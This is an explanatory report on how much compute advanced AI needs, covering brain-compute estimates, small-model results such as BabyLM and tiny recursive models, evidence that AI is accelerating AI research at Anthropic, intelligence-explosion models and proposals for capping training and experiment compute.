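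Other people betting on new methods have raised similar sums. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the news site Transformer, describes two companies that have each raised over $1 billion. AMI Labs, led by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is building world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence and wants AI that learns entirely from its own experience. The head of another start-up compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and according to the article, they will probably need much more data. Founders raise money for salaries and security as well as chips, but few of these companies seem to be planning for modest hardware.

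### How much computing does a brain do?

The case for training advanced AI on modest hardware depends heavily on how much computing power is needed to match the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this. One method estimates how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Another takes the computing power used to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

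Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. That is about the speed of one H100. A person lives through 10^9 seconds in a little over 30 years, so:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is a hundredth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, and for a much higher figure that he thinks is less than 10 per cent likely to be too low.

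| Brain's computing (FLOP per second) | Over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with a 10^26 FLOP run | Time on 1,000 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | One ten-thousandth | 3 hours |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | One hundredth | 12 days |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | The same | 3 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10,000 times more | 32,000 years |

On the central estimate, a lifetime of learning fits easily within a large company's budget but is ten times too big to count as a small-scale experiment. Byrnes's figure is 50 times lower than the central estimate and corresponds to a brain that performs 2 × 10^13 operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

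A computer also needs enough memory, in addition to performing enough operations. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes, about the memory of 125,000 H100s. An AI that learns like a brain wouldn't have to copy every connection, but a chip fast enough to run it could still have far too little memory.

The more serious problem is that Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a finished system, not to train one. Multiplying that estimate by 30 years assumes that the AI learns as efficiently as a person, and no known algorithm does. With existing methods, training a system takes far more compute than running it. An image classifier in Carlsmith's report needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained on 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played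 ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000.

### Why cheap to run may not mean cheap to find

A newborn's brain is also the product of a very long search, which an estimate based on a 30-year lifetime leaves out. A 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which drew on Carlsmith's work, estimated that nervous systems did around 10^41 FLOP of computing over evolution, far more than any conceivable data centre could do. Researchers don't have to repeat that search, because they can study brains, use mathematics and test ideas deliberately.

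As Byrnes points out, the size of the genome limits how complicated the answer can be. At two bits per letter, the human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. But a short answer can still be very hard to find. An encryption key can be 16 bytes long, and no computer could find it by trying every possibility. Byrnes accepts that a simple idea may take decades to discover, and he doesn't expect this one before about 2030.

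Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He argues that someone will have an inefficient version of the new method before anyone has an efficient one. He suggests the inefficient version might need 1,000 times more compute than a human lifetime to match top experts. That is 10^27 FLOP on Carlsmith's central estimate, which is more than the largest known training runs used, and 2 × 10^25 on Byrnes's, which a big company could easily afford but a small group could not. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

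The two disagree about what would slow progress. Byrnes doesn't see what could hold the method back for long once it began to work, and thinks about 100,000 neuroscience papers would supply any missing details. Greenblatt replies that the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop. He also cites Go as evidence against Byrnes, estimating from AlphaGo Zero's results that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

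Greenblatt's objection doesn't rule out inventing a new way of learning with little compute. A researcher might find the central idea on one chip, in a toy problem, but be unable to show that it was better than a language model at anything people wanted. Someone with more compute would then provide the convincing demonstration.

### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the best-known opposing view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". His central claim is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Rogers, 2026). Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers at first made progress by building human knowledge into their programs, but as computers got faster, programs that relied on search or learning overtook those programs.

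Rogers separates a hard reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods based on human knowledge have tended to lose to methods based on computation. The soft reading fits the evidence better, and it doesn't count against Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm, which is general and learns everything from experience. Silver, who studied under Sutton, is pursuing a method of that kind. The essay does count against small systems that do well because their designers built in the structure of the problem, since such systems have often failed to improve with more compute.

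"The Scaling Hypothesis", which the pseudonymous writer Gwern published after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, goes further, proposing that once researchers have a simple design that can absorb more and more compute, larger versions will acquire more sophisticated behaviour without further insights. Gwern also points out that human brains are built much like those of other primates but are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so size may explain much of the difference in ability. Byrnes uses the same similarity to argue that the underlying algorithm must be simple. Both can be right, in which case the missing algorithm would also need a large network to produce advanced abilities.

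Gwern later proposed a fairly testable hypothesis that comes close to combining the two. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* suggests that brains learn efficiently because they have vastly more adjustable connections than they need and change them in very large steps. Networks trained that way might generalise well from little data and compute, yet perform badly until near the end of training. A researcher who used a small network or stopped early would then miss the effect, as someone could have missed grokking.

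Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if a new method began small, developers would soon scale it up. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up, but they now have the data centres. The post also estimates a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as the Transformer within three years, using the rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. This forecast deserves little weight because it is based on one interval, but the point about existing data centres doesn't depend on it.

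Large companies are also looking for new methods. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the original Transformer network, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### Tiny recursive models

The small systems that have attracted the most attention solve the grid puzzles of the first two ARC-AGI tests. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and two layers. It starts with a rough answer and a set of internal notes, then repeatedly passes both through the same network, improving the notes and using them to correct the answer.

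The Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45 per cent on the first version of the test and 8 per cent on the harder second version, better than many large language models of the time. ARC Prize tested the model on puzzles it keeps private and measured slightly lower scores of 40 and 6 per cent. Training took about three days on four H100s, which is at most 10^21 FLOP.

Later tests cast doubt on the explanation. When ARC Prize replaced the larger model's special design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about 5 points. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered more. The model scored 41 per cent when its training included other puzzles, and still scored 31 per cent when the team trained it only on the test puzzles' worked examples, so most of its ability came from practice on those particular puzzles.

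Researchers found something similar in the Tiny Recursive Model, whose accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the code identifying each puzzle with a blank or random one. The model had reached most of its correct answers by the end of the first round of refinement, and voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Vakde's small transformer scored almost as high without the Tiny Recursive Model's design.

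These models show that a network can learn a surprising amount from a few examples when its designer chooses the training procedure well. But they have to train on a new puzzle's examples before they can solve it, and they cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Nobody has shown that a much larger version would acquire such abilities. Small systems have kept improving at the puzzles since then.

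### Learning language from a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from as many words as a child hears. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The larger limit is less than a hundred-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train its V3 base model.

The best entries of 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests, which cover grammar and basic language understanding. They used a modified version of BERT, a design that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on simple sentences before harder ones, mostly without success. A design that predicted both hidden words and next words won in 2024.

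That year the organisers also found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher. Some teams had passed over the same text hundreds of times, and from 2025 the rules allowed only ten passes. The models therefore needed less data partly because they used more compute, though the amounts were tiny. A model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words 500 times uses about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

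BabyLM is good evidence that learning basic grammar doesn't require trillions of words, so part of the gap between how much language children and models need isn't fundamental. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, which the winning models were not built for. It also doesn't test Byrnes's idea directly, because the models still learn by predicting human text. Children learn words along with sights, sounds and the results of their own actions. BabyLM's 2024 competition included a category that combined pictures with text, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models.

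### Where the rival predictions stand

Byrnes and the defenders of scaling disagree most clearly about how capable language models can become. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of when this prediction might be properly tested. If the horizons keep doubling at the current pace, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years, and to ten working years in just under three. But METR's tasks have checkable answers, while running a company mostly doesn't, so progress at running companies could be much slower.

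Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library or a search engine, and this already looks doubtful. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might go unsolved for a long time even if it had an elegant solution. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof. By Alpöge's account, Claude was far ahead of him near the end, so it did much more than a search engine could. Byrnes could reply that a proof can be checked line by line, whereas a new learning method has to be tried out. Even so, the result makes it more likely that large models will help find whatever comes after them.

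Sutskever's forecast that scaling would keep bringing improvements has held up well. His claim that a hundredfold increase would not transform AI remains untested, because no developer has scaled up that much since. The evidence on the missing ingredient is mixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, another article published by Transformer, reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, deployed models still normally keep fixed parameters and rely on notes. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data during training, and suspects that developers have mainly given them more and better data.

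The prediction that matters most for modest hardware is how a new method would arrive, and it is also the hardest to test. Greenblatt expects the method to become useful gradually, first on large clusters and probably in combination with language models. Byrnes expects it to look like a niche research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, and he puts its arrival somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Both would therefore expect the lack of any impressive brain-like system in 2026, so it does not favour either view. Early evidence for Byrnes's view would be a small model that started from random parameters, learned several unrelated skills from its own experience, and then picked up a new one about as fast as a person.

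## Does computing for experiments limit progress, and would a cap slow it?

Leading AI companies use far more computing to look for better methods than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than on final training runs. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds back progress, governments could slow AI development by limiting those chips. But a limit would do less if AI systems can get more research out of the same chips, and progress could then speed up without new hardware.

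### What the computing pays for

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 per cent of full speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of the quarter's spending. Much of the $10 billion pays for serving users, but the rest could still pay for a great many experiments.

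In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He wrote that most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress, and that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's training compute. But he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can use a growing stock of chips to find better methods while its final training runs stay about the same size.

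Kaplan's account is valuable because outsiders can't measure this well. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind existing estimates of software progress could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers this gap a huge handicap for the two companies, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. But a company that follows others can skip many experiments by copying what has already worked, so we can't infer much from its progress about how many experiments the leaders need.

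### What researchers told Forethought

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each of their colleagues replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times faster than a person, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times faster.

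Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They expected AI workers to write code faster, stop unpromising runs early and avoid subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question. They disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so finding more of those would help a great deal.

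The interviewees expected faster coding to help small experiments most. Writing the code for these experiments usually takes longer than running it, so faster programmers could test many more ideas. Large experiments would gain less, because researchers have generally removed the bugs at small scale first. But one researcher warned that some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

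Some work needs few chips at any stage. The researchers mentioned better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning. One of them said fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute.

The interviewers chose five people from their own professional networks, which Forethought acknowledges is a small and unrepresentative sample. The interviews also took place before AI wrote much of the leading companies' code. The answers are more useful for explaining where chips matter than for estimating a speed-up.

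### Fourfold labour, twofold progress

Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for the pace of software progress, which includes better algorithms, data and training methods:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here compute means the compute used for experiments, and labour and compute both start at 1. Quadrupling labour while compute stays the same multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling compute alone multiplies progress by about 1.9, and quadrupling both multiplies it by exactly 4. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour.

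Labour here includes meetings and thinking as well as writing code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean AI help was as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, across all of these activities. Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

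With 900 times the labour, the formula gives 42 times the progress, about double the interviewees' highest guess. But 30 people working in parallel usually achieve less than one person given 30 times as long, because they have to coordinate and some work must happen in sequence. If we count only the 30-fold increase in speed, the formula gives 6.5 times the progress, well within the interviewees' range.

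The formula has no upper limit, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Critics of the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself dispute this. They often use a more general formula from economics:

progress = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, which is close to Greenblatt's. When ρ is negative, adding labour alone raises progress only up to a ceiling. The table shows the effect of extra labour with compute held at 1.

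| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI has pointed to research on American factories that implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster.

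In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds that factory estimates usually come from periods when the ratio of labour to equipment changed about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. He adds that the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

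Over longer periods, businesses also reorganise to make better use of what they have most of, and economists' estimates of ρ over these periods are closer to zero. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. They could also choose the route to better AI that needed the fewest chips, so a chip shortage would stop them only if it blocked every route.

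He concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible. He bases that judgement on reasoning and conversations with researchers, not on measurements. The interviews cannot confirm his range, since a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour fits any ρ from −1 to −0.1. Observing today's companies won't soon determine ρ either, because with ten times the labour, the last four rows of the table differ by less than a third.

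### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI has already sped up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1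 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than it looked.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

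Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that last conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

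If AI really doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in two steps.

1. A model's overall ability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If growth in training compute doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double overall progress. If they accounted for half of the earlier growth, they must improve three times as fast; if they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times.
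2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the required speed-up.

Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra assumes that algorithms need to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar range of about 3.5 to 7.4 times. Cotra thinks the multiple needed now might be closer to 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it is 12.

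### Did more chips cause much of the acceleration?

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI did not lead Anthropic to increase its experiment compute faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would have had a strong reason to do so. In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55, so each additional chip becomes more useful when AI makes researchers more productive. If chips cost the same as before, it is worth buying more until compute has grown by the same factor as labour.

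If AI doubles effective labour and the company responds by doubling experiment compute, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, it would rise only 1.46-fold. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. Applying that split to the 80 per cent that METR attributed to AI gives 44 per cent for AI's direct help and 36 per cent for additional experiment compute.

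METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from experiment compute. The assessment also found no significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, but Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

The weakest assumption is that additional chips cost the same as existing ones, because Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from final training runs and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, calculates how much this matters. AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5 times whenever experiment compute doubles. Anthropic would then add less than a third,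 on a logarithmic scale, of the extra compute that the simple version predicts.

The staff estimates count against Tadepalli's version. If labour had risen 12-fold and Anthropic had also used 12 times as much experiment compute as it otherwise would have, the formula would predict research 12 times faster. METR found nothing close to that. Either employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or experiment compute grew more slowly than labour, or new ideas have become much harder to find.

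Data on how Anthropic divides its chips could reduce this uncertainty. You's spending figures combine research with serving users, so they don't show whether experiments have taken a larger share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. If published regularly, these figures would show whether experiment compute began to grow faster when AI started helping researchers.

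The two accounts share some policy implications, because even direct help from AI is more useful when researchers have chips to test their ideas. They differ on how much of the recent acceleration a company would have lost if it could not have added chips.

### Are near-frontier experiments the scarce resource?

Even when chips are scarce, more efficient algorithms can let researchers run more experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Davidson thinks the factory comparison is seriously flawed because it treats the essential input as fixed.

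A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, for example those using 1 per cent of a company's compute. More efficient algorithms cannot increase that number, because each experiment is defined by its share of the compute. If the advantages of important methods can be seen only in experiments of that size, even clever researchers with a fixed stock of chips will eventually have to wait for chips to run them.

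Davidson replies, as he did to Josephson, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs and that algorithmic progress has not slowed as near-frontier experiments have become rarer. They became rarer because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the ten years before he wrote.

If most measured progress came from a few scale-dependent methods, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, progress could look steady even while researchers found fewer new methods. That would weaken the second reply. The first reply has better support, because small runs were enough to show that the advantages of the Transformer and mixture-of-experts grow with scale.

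The trend may also have reversed at Anthropic. Its spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, while most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If its final training runs have grown more slowly than its research budget, it can now run more experiments near their size than it could before.

### Scale-dependent methods and the software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms and the improved AI then improves them faster, without more hardware. In 2025 Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that it would produce at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips.

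Many forecasts depend on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In a common version of the model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Researchers usually estimate r from years when training runs were growing rapidly. But compute would stay roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion, so scale-dependent methods would not get the boost that larger runs gave them in the past.

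Increasing compute could greatly boost gains in algorithmic efficiency. Forethought reports an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels developers used, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress since that switch would look much slower.

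Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this biases r upwards but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new set of algorithms with a recent one. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times more efficient.

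The company can remove the bias by training a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3.

The difference is modest because the interval is short. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew as compute^0.28. A gain that grows at this rate rises only 1.4-fold when compute triples, but about 7-fold when compute grows a thousandfold. Estimates that go back many years are therefore affected far more.

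The remaining bias matters most when r is close to the threshold. Because r uses growth rates, the comparison should use logarithms, and going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about 24 per cent. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still implies acceleration, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which implies that progress fades. Davidson can only guess how companies measure progress, so he asks them to publish the data needed to make the correction.

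Forethought, however, raises the possibility that larger runs make new kinds of method worth finding. If so, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could discover at 10^32 FLOP. An intelligence explosion that started with much larger computers might reveal improvements that nobody can detect today.

### Capping the size of training runs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Several proposals for slowing AI development would limit computing.

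The simplest cap limits the size of a single run. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set this limit at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about four years a permitted run would match a 10^26 FLOP run that uses today's methods. The drafters therefore also wanted to restrict research on algorithms, though they acknowledged that this may be controversial and is normally a bad idea.

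The cap lasts longer if efficiency gains depend on scale. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles every 13 months, as in the estimate for 10^18 FLOP, closing the same hundredfold gap takes about seven years. Forethought concludes that a firm cap on run size would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that there would be less need to ban research.

The opposite plan is to let training runs grow while holding back algorithmic progress. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Forethought discusses, training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. This plan would work less well than its supporters hope, because scale-dependent methods are easier to recognise in larger runs.

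A cap on run size leaves companies free to run any number of smaller experiments. About half of the methods in Barnett's catalogue came from work that used no more compute than training GPT-2 took. Researchers could also find a scale-dependent method under the cap and save it until the cap ended, when it might help much more than it had in the experiments. The cap would delay testing the method at full size more than it would delay inventing it.

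The level of the cap matters too. A limit of 10^26 FLOP per run would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, while companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

### Capping experiment compute

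A limit on total research computing would restrict the small and medium-sized runs that a cap on run size allows. Tadepalli argues that his analysis favours such limits. In Greenblatt's formula, halving experiment compute slows progress by 27 per cent, and a tenfold cut slows it by 65 per cent. To make up for the tenfold cut, AI would have to raise labour about 6.6-fold. If ρ is negative, making up for it would take even more labour and might be impossible.

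Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to specify what such a limit should cover. A definition has to slow progress even when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy both requirements, but would also restrict safety research and public access to models. They therefore exempt some safety work and product development, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that improves AI.

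They treat activities that use little computing as negligible, which is sensible if progress comes mainly from large numbers of experiments. That assumption would fail in the case Byrnes worries about, where a small group uses a few chips to find a decisive new way of learning. Even then, a limit might slow others' later efforts to scale the method up, if that took many chips.

### Capping pretraining loss

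Pachocki suggests limiting measured results instead of inputs such as compute. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Better algorithms lower loss, as more compute does, so a company could not escape a limit on loss by making training more efficient.

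Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees several problems with basing a limit on it, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3. Companies could also change the loss figure by altering the training method or the test format. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than improving pretraining.

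A shared number would also be hard to choose, because each company measures loss on its own code. A common test would solve that problem only if companies kept its text out of their training data.

| Limit | What it would still allow | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | Any number of smaller experiments | Finding methods that need less compute |
| Total experiment compute | A large run with known methods | Relabelling research as safety work or product development |
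| Pretraining loss | Gains from reinforcement learning | Changing the training mix or the test |

Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of models' overall abilities, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The last measure would most directly reflect the feedback loop that Amodei and Kaplan want to control, but it is also the hardest to agree on. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and still called its 80 per cent figure a guess.
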